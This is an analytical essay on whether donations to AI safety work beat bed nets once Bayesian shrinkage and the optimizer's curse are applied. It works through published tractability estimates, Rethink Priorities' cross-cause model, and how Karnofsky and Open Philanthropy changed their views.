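With a claim of 100, the AI project is ahead only when the comparison uses the mean and the most generous prior. With a claim of 10,000, it is ahead in every comparison except the median under the narrow prior, though its lead in the mean under that prior is tiny.

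The break-even claim is the one at which the AI project exactly ties with the nets:

| Prior | Break-even claim by median | Break-even claim by mean |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 1, spread 1 | 197 | 6.4 |
| Centre 0.07, spread 1 | 6,100 | 197 |
| Centre 1, spread 0.5 | 140,000 | 9,000 |

The threshold of 6.4 is odd, because it lets a vague claim of 7 times the benchmark beat a solid claim of 10 times. This happens only because the donor already expected 14 times the benchmark from an option she knew nothing about. The prior centred on 0.07 is a fairer test for someone who ranks by the mean. Under that prior, an AI project is worth choosing only if its claimed value is at least about 197 times the benchmark, or 20 times the claimed value of the nets.

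### Money that does nothing or does harm

The log-normal prior leaves out the possibility that AI safety work achieves nothing or makes matters worse.

If the posterior mean of 31 describes only the size of the project's effect when it has one, the donor has to multiply it by the chance of helping minus the chance of doing equal harm. Suppose the project has a 40% chance of helping, a 50% chance of doing nothing, and a 10% chance of doing equal harm. The mean falls to 0.3 × 31, or about 9, slightly less than the nets' 10, and the median falls to zero. The AI project has the higher mean as long as the difference between the chances of helping and harming is more than about one-third.

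The donor doesn't need to deduct for the chance of failure if the claim already includes it. Estimates of AI safety work more often leave out the chance of harm. In the comments on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, the student's career estimate, one reader called this the biggest omission. The reader believed much past safety research had made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The student suggested a 90% chance that safety research lowers the risk and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, which would cut the estimate by only a fifth. If the chances were 55% and 45%, the estimate would fall by nine-tenths.

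A larger future multiplies a project's possible harm and its possible benefit by the same factor. If the harm is more likely than the benefit and would be just as large, the project has a negative expected value however many lives depend on it.

### What a billion dollars of safety work might buy

Published estimates of tractability usually give how many basis points of risk a given sum removes. A basis point is a chance of one in 10,000. Eight billion people are alive today, so removing one basis point of extinction risk saves 800,000 of them in expectation. Saving that many with bed nets, at $4,000 a life, would cost $3.2 billion. Counting only people now alive, safety work therefore matches bed nets if it removes 0.31 basis points per billion dollars.

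The most recent estimate of the actual figure is in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), published in July but based on work he did some years earlier for SoGive, a charity evaluator. He guessed that the whole AI safety community had lowered existential risk by 0.01 to 2 percentage points, and divided that by the community's cost, which he estimated from 300 to 10,000 people, $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year, and three to seven years of work so far. The median result was $26.7 million per basis point, or 37 basis points per billion dollars. That is about 120 times as cost-effective as nets, even without counting future generations.

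A donor with a fixed budget should average the good done per dollar. In NunoSempere's model, this comes to 136 basis points per billion dollars, or 435 times as good as nets. Averaging the cost per basis point instead gives about $94 billion, which would make safety work roughly 30 times worse than nets. A few simulations in which the work achieves almost nothing dominate that mean, because their cost per basis point is enormous. NunoSempere gives both figures and warns that one is not the inverse of the other.

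The student's April 2026 estimate can be converted to the same units. The student assumed that the field has accumulated about 15,000 researcher-years of work and that doubling this would remove 5% of the risk. At an assumed $100,000 per researcher-year, the doubling would cost $1.5 billion. It would remove about 2.5 basis points of risk per billion dollars using the mistaken 0.75% chance of catastrophe, and about 83 using the forecasters' actual 25%.

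Two older figures come from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares causes. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, a talk on its work, presented calculations by her colleague Laura Duffy, who says surveys of researchers typically put an effective project at 0.1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars. NunoSempere reports that the default settings of the organisation's 2023 model were a reduction of 0.6 percentage points for $8 billion to $20 billion. He converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so the correct cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

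Greaves and MacAskill's assumption, that $1 billion cuts a 0.1% risk by a hundredth, is the most cautious of all:

| Estimate, newest first | Basis points per $1 billion | Multiple of nets, counting only people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere, median | 37 | 120 |
| Student's estimate, as published | 2.5 | 8 |
| Student's estimate, with the 25% forecast | 83 | 270 |
| Researcher surveys in Clatterbuck's talk | 0.1 to 10 | 0.3 to 32 |
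| Rethink Priorities' 2023 defaults | 3 to 7.5 | 10 to 24 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The last column also gives the largest discount, relative to nets, that each estimate can take before nets become the better choice. The worked example gives a rough idea of the discount to expect. Under the prior whose average option equals the benchmark, the estimate for an AI project has to be 20 times the estimate for nets to win by the mean. NunoSempere's median, at 120 times nets, passes. It is 1,200 times the benchmark and shrinks about 70-fold to 17 times, roughly twice the corrected figure for nets. The student's estimate passes in its corrected version but not as published. Rethink Priorities' defaults pass only near the top of their range. Greaves and MacAskill's figure loses to nets before any correction, so their case depends entirely on future people. At the tractability they use,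 at least 25 billion lives would have to be at stake for safety work to match nets.

These figures also allow a check on the error spread of one order of magnitude for tractability. The published estimates of how much risk a billion dollars removes differ by more than a factor of 300 when each range is represented by its midpoint. The check is weak because some estimates are deliberately cautious, they start from different levels of risk, and the people who produced them had read many of the same sources.

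The figures may also not apply to new donations, because NunoSempere's calculation gives the average effect of past work rather than the effect of the next dollar. A comment on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, an earlier estimate, points out that a field of 500 researchers probably has much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have. If so, the average effect per researcher overstates what one more would add.

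Funding has grown quickly since most of these estimates were made. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million committed to AI safety work in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. If each doubling of total effort removes the same share of the risk, as the student assumed, then tripling the total cuts the value of the next dollar to a third. The commitments expected in 2026 would almost triple this funder's total since 2024, but the whole field's total would grow by less because it also includes earlier spending and other funders. On the other hand, faster progress in AI may have made good safety work more urgent or easier to test.

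### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

Rethink Priorities launched a more ambitious comparison in May 2026. Its Cross-Cause Fund divides donations among funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, using a model that scores them all on one scale. The model simulates a range of possible results for each fund, then scores that range under several worldviews, which differ on how to value animals, the distant future and risk.

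Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* lists the scores under a risk-neutral worldview that values only humans and gives some weight to the distant future. GiveWell's fund scores about 20,000, and the AI safety fund scores 1.1 × 10³⁰. No plausible shrinkage factor would close this gap of 25 orders of magnitude. The biosecurity and nuclear funds score ten times higher than the AI safety fund.

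Then the same worldview becomes skeptical of the best outcomes. The model counts results fully up to the 97.5th percentile, gives them rapidly less weight above that, and ignores the top 0.1%:

| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Score with the best outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI safety | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
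| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

GiveWell's score hardly changes, since its best results are not much better than its typical ones. All three catastrophe funds become harmful in expectation, and the AI fund becomes by far the worst. This reversal is more extreme than the one in the worked example because the model allows for projects that raise the risk of extinction.

The AI fund's two scores imply that its expected value is a small difference between two huge numbers. The best outcomes contribute a gain of about 2.8 × 10³¹, and the rest of the distribution contributes a loss of about 2.7 × 10³¹. If the gain were only 4% smaller, the fund's expected value would be zero. For the biosecurity fund, the gain would have to be about 96% smaller. The AI fund's score of 10³⁰ would stay large under almost any discount that applied equally to the gains and the losses, but if a donor shrinks the gains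 slightly more than the losses, the score becomes negative.

The way a donor combines the two views also matters. Suppose a donor has 80% confidence in the skeptical view and 20% in the risk-neutral one. If the donor splits the money in those proportions and follows each view with its share, 80% goes to GiveWell and 20% to biosecurity. If the donor averages the scores instead, everything goes to biosecurity, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far larger than the other scores. The AI fund's average would be strongly negative, and would stay negative unless the donor was about 96% confident in the risk-neutral view.

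These scores depend heavily on the distant future. In the comments on Rethink Priorities (2026), which announced the fund, Duffy confirmed that any meaningful weight on results more than 500 years away gives the catastrophe funds very large scores. She added that the fund's recommendations draw on 14 worldviews, some of which give that period no weight. The organisation's 2023 model had a related problem, because the mean for existential risk work depended on outcomes so rare that a default run of 150,000 samples would probably miss them. According to a reader's question on *Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model*, existential risk work ranked first only after billions of samples.

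The 2026 model does not appear to correct for selection. It allocates money in increments of $2 million to whichever funds score highest at that point, a procedure that the optimizer's curse affects. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes discounts for effects that fade over time and for effects whose direction nobody can judge, and the skeptical profiles give less weight to extreme simulations. None of these adjustments uses a prior for how good such funds usually are, or depends on how many funds the model compares.

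Discounting extreme simulations has some of the same effect as Bayesian shrinkage, since it lowers the estimates for the most uncertain funds the most. But the discount depends on the spread the modellers chose. If they put too narrow a range around a wrong value, the simulated results stay close together and the discount barely changes the estimate. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* acknowledges that most inputs are still single numbers, although the methodology page describes probability distributions for all of them. The cutoff at the 97.5th percentile is also a judgment call, as the organisation says, and a different cutoff would have changed the results.

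The optimizer's curse probably matters little to a choice between GiveWell and a fund that scores 10²⁶ times higher, but it matters much more to a choice among the catastrophe funds. Biosecurity scores about 1% higher than nuclear in the risk-neutral scores, and that difference determines where the first $10 million goes. If the three catastrophe funds were equally good and their estimates had independent errors of 1.22 orders of magnitude, the top fund would on average be overestimated about elevenfold.

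When the organisation does correct an estimate, it uses judgment, much as GiveWell does. After the fund's first payout, a staff member explained in the comments on Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* how they had estimated the effect of cage-free hen campaigns. They cut one charity's own figure by 70% because new money would probably achieve less than past money had, and called the 70% a rough guess. An evaluator of AI safety has to make the same adjustment with even less evidence.

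### The case that counts only people now alive

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether preventing catastrophes would pass the ordinary cost-benefit test that the US government applies to road safety and pollution rules, without appealing to the distant future. They expect a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

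A reduction of that size saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $646 billion if each is valued at $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, and the total is discounted at 7% a year as if all the benefit came at the end of the decade. Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, so the package is worth its cost even if only the benefit to them is counted.

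On these cautious figures, the package fails the test if it removes less than about 0.06 percentage points of risk, so the estimate of 0.1 points can't be cut by much. But 0.1 points is a lower bound, and their best guess is 0.5. The package would still pass if that estimate were cut eightfold, or about sixfold if only Americans now alive count. With the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, it would pass even after a 20-fold cut.

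Shrinkage also lowers the estimate less here, because the number of people at stake is known and the official values of a life differ by little more than a factor of two. Most of the error is in the estimate of how much risk the package removes. If the average proposal breaks even and the prior is log-normal, shrinkage moves the package toward breaking even, but its expected benefit always stays above its cost. The package can fail the cost-benefit test only if the average proposal of this kind costs more than its benefits are worth, which is a real possibility for programmes meant to prevent unprecedented events.

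A package can pass this test and still save fewer lives per dollar than bed nets. At Shulman and Thornley's best guess, theirs saves 25 million lives worldwide in expectation, or one for every $16,000. That is good value for a government prepared to spend millions to save one of its citizens, but it is four times the cost of saving a life with nets.

The AI part of the package may be more cost-effective than the whole. It accounts for at most $10 billion, and most of the rest is for pandemics. To match bed nets at $4,000 per life saved, the AI spending would have to reduce risk by 0.05 percentage points, a tenth of the reduction they expect from the entire package. They don't say how much of that reduction comes from AI work. A tenth seems a modest requirement, since they consider AI the largest of the three risks, but this is still a guess about tractability.

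*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) makes a stronger claim about what society should be willing to pay. In its model, a planner facing even a 1% risk would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove it, and the paper concludes that the world underinvests in AI safety on a "colossal" scale. This calculation compares a world with the risk to a world without it, so it shows that removing the risk would be very valuable if money could do it. It doesn't estimate how much another billion dollars would reduce the risk.

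Estimates that count future generations have a much larger error in the value at stake. Clatterbuck reports that the expected value of the future varies by a factor of 110 million, depending on how fast value grows and whether risk stays constant or falls after a dangerous period. If that range, about eight orders of magnitude, covers two standard deviations either way, the standard deviation of the error in the stakes is 2 orders of magnitude instead of 0.5. The weight on the whole estimate then falls from 0.4 to 0.16. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, use standard models of population growth to dispute that counting future people makes preventing extinction the top priority.

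Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate puts AI safety at 4,000 times nets, or 40,000 times the benchmark if nets are worth 10 times the benchmark. With a weight of 0.16 and the prior whose average option equals the benchmark, its posterior mean is about 5 times the benchmark, below the 8 for nets. NunoSempere's claim of 120 times nets, which counts only people now alive, is much smaller but has a higher posterior mean, 17. Greaves and MacAskill's main figure, 40 trillion times nets, has the highest posterior mean, about 220, even though the correction reduces it by 12 orders of magnitude. With an error spread of 3 orders of magnitude for the stakes instead of 2, its posterior mean would be about 20.

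If future people exist and their lives are good, saving them can only add to the benefit for people alive today. The lower estimate comes from treating the stakes as one uncertain number that could fall far below eight billion lives, which is impossible if everyone alive is at risk. A donor can avoid this mistake by estimating the benefits to living people and to future people separately, shrinking each estimate according to its own error, and adding the two. Her doubts about the numbers for the distant future then don't reduce the estimated benefit to living people.

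## What funders who accept the corrections have done

After correction, the AI safety project and the bed nets are so close that the choice of prior determines which ranks higher. Karnofsky and Amodei, who worked out the 2011 argument for shrinkage, have both had reason to face that choice since. Karnofsky later helped choose causes at Open Philanthropy, and Amodei has promised to give away most of his wealth.

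### Amodei's comments in 2011

A few days after the 2011 post appeared on the GiveWell blog, Amodei added his own opinions, separate from the mathematics, in the comments. He accepted expected value as a goal but thought it a poor working method. He compared calculating the expected value of something like the rule of law to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. He had written up the Bayesian adjustment to show that raw estimates mislead, but he thought the adjustment was too error-prone to use for real decisions.

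A commenter, Jonah S., replied that intuition often misses differences of several orders of magnitude, so explicit models should help donors compare catastrophic risks with foreign aid. Amodei disagreed, saying that most of the extreme threats people proposed were poorly understood and far off, and that some might not be real. He considered biological warfare an enormous potential problem, but thought people could do little about it yet. In his view, any calculation would favour useful action if it were possible, and there was nothing to calculate otherwise. He also expected the military to spend hundreds of billions of dollars once such a danger became clear, which would leave little for private donors to add.

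For these reasons, he doubted that he would ever face a "meaningful practical choice" between an existential-risk charity and a poverty charity. Jonah S. answered that the choice would arise as soon as some advocacy group had a good record and could use more money.

Amodei argued as if tractability were a yes-or-no question. In the corrected comparison it is a very uncertain quantity, so a donor may have to choose even when nobody is sure the work helps. Amodei did allow for a period in which private donations might matter before governments took over.

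His view of the danger has since changed. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reports his estimate for AI, which covers more than extinction. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he said all of Anthropic's co-founders had committed to giving away 80% of their wealth. Anyone giving away that much has to choose between causes, though as head of an AI company he is not a neutral judge of AI safety as a cause.

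### Karnofsky's review of the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky took AI seriously before he wrote the 2011 post. In June 2010 he told GiveWell readers that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", but that the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was not a strong opportunity for donors. He set out his reasons in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012).

The institute wanted to design a superintelligent system with provably safe goals. Karnofsky thought that switching on such a system would have a more than 90% chance of ending in catastrophe, even if 100 outstanding experts had checked the proof, because a small mistake would be enough and nobody could test the theory first. He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out a route and leaves the user to decide whether to take it, whereas an agent would act on its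 own conclusion. He thought there was also a more than 90% chance that the institute's theory would be irrelevant to the AI people eventually built.

He had doubts about the organisation too. It had few impressive endorsements and rarely set goals it could clearly fail to meet. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

The review makes little use of shrinkage. Karnofsky expected the institute's work either to have no effect or to increase the risk. Shrinking a positive estimate toward zero can't produce that conclusion, which depends on specific claims about AI. He used the 2011 argument only against supporters who said the stakes justified a donation however small the chance of success.

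He also judged the organisation separately from the cause. He called reducing existential risk a "relatively high-potential cause" and suggested that donors committed to it put their money in a fund until better organisations appeared. He warned that people tend to base their priors about a new project on the organisations they have heard of, which are mostly the successful ones, so they expect too much.

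### Cluster thinking

By 2014 Karnofsky had found that some readers thought the 2011 framework was flawed and many had not engaged with it. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) defends the same attitude with less mathematics. A sequence thinker builds one model, makes a best guess at each step, and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at a decision from several perspectives, notes what each one recommends, and gives more weight to the more robust ones, by which Karnofsky meant those whose conclusions would probably survive more information and better thinking.

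Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then applies discounts for uncertainty, expert opinion and track record. In the example, she halves the vaccine estimate twice and cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn. That leaves a quarter of the first estimate and 1/8,000 of the second. The space charity still has the higher estimate if its original figure was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, which is easy to reach by counting enough future lives.

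A cluster thinker, by contrast, counts the calculation in favour of the space charity but gives it little weight because it is so uncertain, and would give it no more if the result were larger. Karnofsky called this sandboxing. For example, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising. He also described a "regression to normality", which works roughly like a skeptical prior by requiring more robust support for stranger conclusions.

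Sandboxing is stricter than shrinkage with a constant error spread, under which a larger claim still counts for more. It is closer to Karnofsky's 2011 assumption that the error grows with the claim. Sandboxing requires no figures for the prior or the error, but the donor still has to judge how robust each perspective is, and outsiders can't easily check that judgment. It can also discard useful information. If one option really is 1,000 times as good as another, a donor who treats that as one small point in its favour may choose the wrong one.

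One of Karnofsky's several arguments for accepting this drawback was that long chains of reasoning can produce probabilities that are far too high. The economist Robin Hanson had justified signing up for cryonics (having one's body frozen in the hope of later revival) with ten propositions that he thought were each 50% to 80% likely. If the right figure for one of them is one in 100,000, the combined probability is at least 50,000 times too high. Leaving out a necessary condition also makes such estimates too high.

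He also imagined a drunk person who finds a convincing argument for jumping from a height. The person could discount the argument because he is drunk, but he would have to choose the discount with the same impaired judgment. A fixed limit on how much any strange argument can influence him is safer.

Even so, Karnofsky thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because it produces new ideas and exposes assumptions to criticism. He admitted that he had sometimes given such arguments too little weight, including effective altruists' views on which global catastrophic risks were most worrying, because he underestimated how much research supported them. He advised people who wanted to persuade him to make their arguments less uncertain, since showing that an argument had no obvious flaw was not enough.

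### Open Philanthropy's decision in 2016

Two years later, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy would give the subject more senior staff time that year than any other cause. He judged it by the organisation's usual criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability.

He thought the cause was important mainly because of transformative AI, which he defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He put the chance of developing it within 20 years at 10% or more "with moderate robustness", and at 1% or more "with high robustness". The second figure is in effect the first discounted tenfold for doubt. He thought the stakes more than made up for the work having only a 10% chance of being relevant in that time. He did not think a catastrophic accident was very likely overall,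 since he expected people to take precautions.

Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He now thought that researchers could already work on useful problems, such as how to stop a system from tampering with the signal that rewards it. He also thought that philanthropists were good at giving new fields long-term support. But he warned that the work could prove futile or do harm by provoking badly designed regulation. He did not estimate how much each dollar would reduce the risk.

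His longest explanation of the change is Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, from September 2016. The most important factor was a change in how he interpreted experts' silence. Until 2012 he had assumed that computer scientists had strong arguments against MIRI's concerns and weren't bothering to state them. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in these concerns, or afraid of looking unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them.

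Then Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought its message was similar to MIRI's, so he expected researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and he saw no researcher make the argument he had made about tools and agents. After a conference in early 2015, he concluded that there were no strong counterarguments of the kind he had assumed, and that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

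Another of his reasons was that progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, made agents look easier to build than he had expected. He also found that leading staff at MIRI generally argued that their key scenarios had at least a 1% or 10% chance of happening, rather than relying on tiny probabilities.

### What became of the skeptical prior

Karnofsky partly judged that the evidence was strong enough to overcome his prior and partly weakened the prior itself. The reception of *Superintelligence* is an example of the first, because it contradicted a prediction he had made.

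The second began with an assumption Karnofsky had stated in 2011. In the comments on that November's follow-up post on the GiveWell blog, Beckstead doubted that any correction could put existential risk below global health. Karnofsky replied that philanthropy was efficient enough to make him skeptical of any sufficiently large claim about how much good a donation would do. If an opportunity were that good, someone would probably have taken it. By 2016 he believed he had found a hugely important problem that almost no philanthropists were funding. That was evidence against the assumption, so weakening the prior was a reasonable Bayesian step.

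Karnofsky (2016) says in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he also became less skeptical of speculative projects in general. He used to be pessimistic about any idea that people could not improve through repeated trial and error, but reading about the history of philanthropy, science and government changed his mind. He was impressed by research centres such as Bell Labs, and by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who reasoned his way to positions on slavery and women's rights that now look far ahead of their time.

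This history is weaker evidence than the reception of the book. People remember the foundations and thinkers who turned out to be right, and Karnofsky warned about this bias in 2012. He considered it again in 2016 and replied that a handful of large foundations had many successes between them, and that some scientists had been right in several unrelated fields. But one of his sources was a list of 100 claimed successes in philanthropy, which can't show how many similar projects failed.

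The evidence about AI was also less varied than he had recommended in 2011, when he said he trusted conclusions supported by unrelated lines of analysis. The book, its reviews and the conference all covered much the same arguments. They could show that experts had no decisive objection, but they provided little evidence about how much risk a donation would remove, which is the largest source of error in the corrected comparison.

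Karnofsky kept some of his old caution. He still refused to back an idea just because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaw. He thought donors with little time to investigate could reasonably support GiveWell's top charities, and he called his reasons for changing his mind "far from conclusive". He had said in 2011 that he couldn't usefully state his prior as a number, so nobody can calculate how much it changed.

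Karnofsky's social circle had also changed, and by 2016 Beckstead was his colleague and housemate. Karnofsky considered this a relatively minor influence. His later statements about AI involve a clearer conflict of interest, because his wife is the president of Anthropic. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that Open Philanthropy funded, told its podcast listeners about this connection.

### Worldview diversification

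Open Philanthropy followed a policy called worldview diversification instead of moving all its money to AI. Under this policy, a funder splits its budget between outlooks that it finds plausible but can't confidently compare, and spends each share on the best options by that outlook's standards. One outlook might favour measurable help for people alive today, while another gives great weight to future generations. Karnofsky's 2014 essay described a similar approach, in which GiveWell expected to recommend grants in several very different areas without ever settling how much animals or the far future matter.

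In February 2026, Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), wrote in a comment on titotal's charity simulation that the optimizer's curse was an issue for his organisation too. He said it was one of many reasons he still found worldview diversification attractive.

Diversification limits the damage from an overestimate, because a badly overrated cause can take only the share of money set aside for its outlook. It does not make the estimate more accurate, and grantmakers choosing among AI projects can still favour the ones they overrate most. In titotal's simulations, splitting the money helped only when one charity had unusually large errors that the donor didn't know about. A funder who suspects that one outlook's figures are badly wrong is in a similar position.

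Another reader of the same post preferred cluster thinking to a Bayesian correction, arguing that successful forecasters combine several models. A third objected that this evidence is about combining predictions, whereas Karnofsky's method combines decisions. If a donor averages the predictions of several models and then maximises expected value, nothing limits the influence of the most extreme model.

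The corrected comparison can illustrate the objection. Suppose a donor treats its three priors as separate models and, after seeing the estimates, considers them equally likely. With an AI claim of 100 times the benchmark and a nets claim of 10 times, the posterior means are:

| Prior | All to AI safety | All to nets | Half to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1, spread 1 | 31 | 10.3 | 20.7 |
| Centre 0.07, spread 1 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 7.3 |
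| Centre 1, spread 0.5 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Average | 13.6 | 8.4 | 11.0 |

If she maximises the average, she gives everything to AI safety, although nets do better under two of the three priors. If each prior gets one vote, she gives everything to nets. If she allocates a third of the budget according to each prior, AI safety gets one third and nets get two thirds. If the first prior had valued the AI project at 31 million instead of 31, the average would rise to about 10 million, but the vote and the split would stay the same.

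Splitting the money evenly between AI safety and nets achieves at least two thirds of the best result under every prior. Giving everything to AI safety can achieve as little as half of the best result, and giving everything to nets as little as a third. But the even split averages 11.0, about a fifth less than the 13.6 from AI safety alone. A donor who trusts the average and cares only about expected value has no reason to accept that loss, unless AI projects run short of good uses for the money.

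The reader who raised the objection also wanted advocates of cluster thinking to say whether it is a different standard for good decisions or a practical way of meeting the usual one. Karnofsky's essay suggests it is a practical way of meeting the usual standard, since it describes both styles of thinking as approximations to an ideal way of combining beliefs. In that case, ignoring the size of an extreme estimate makes sense only if such estimates usually result from error, a claim he had already made in 2011 using arithmetic.

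Coefficient Giving's spending shows that diversification does not limit a cause's funding for long if the funder's view of the cause changes. It expected to commit about six times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2024, so AI safety funding has grown relative to global health funding unless the latter grew just as fast. A funder that diversifies still has to decide how much to give each outlook, and that depends on how far it trusts the estimates behind that outlook.
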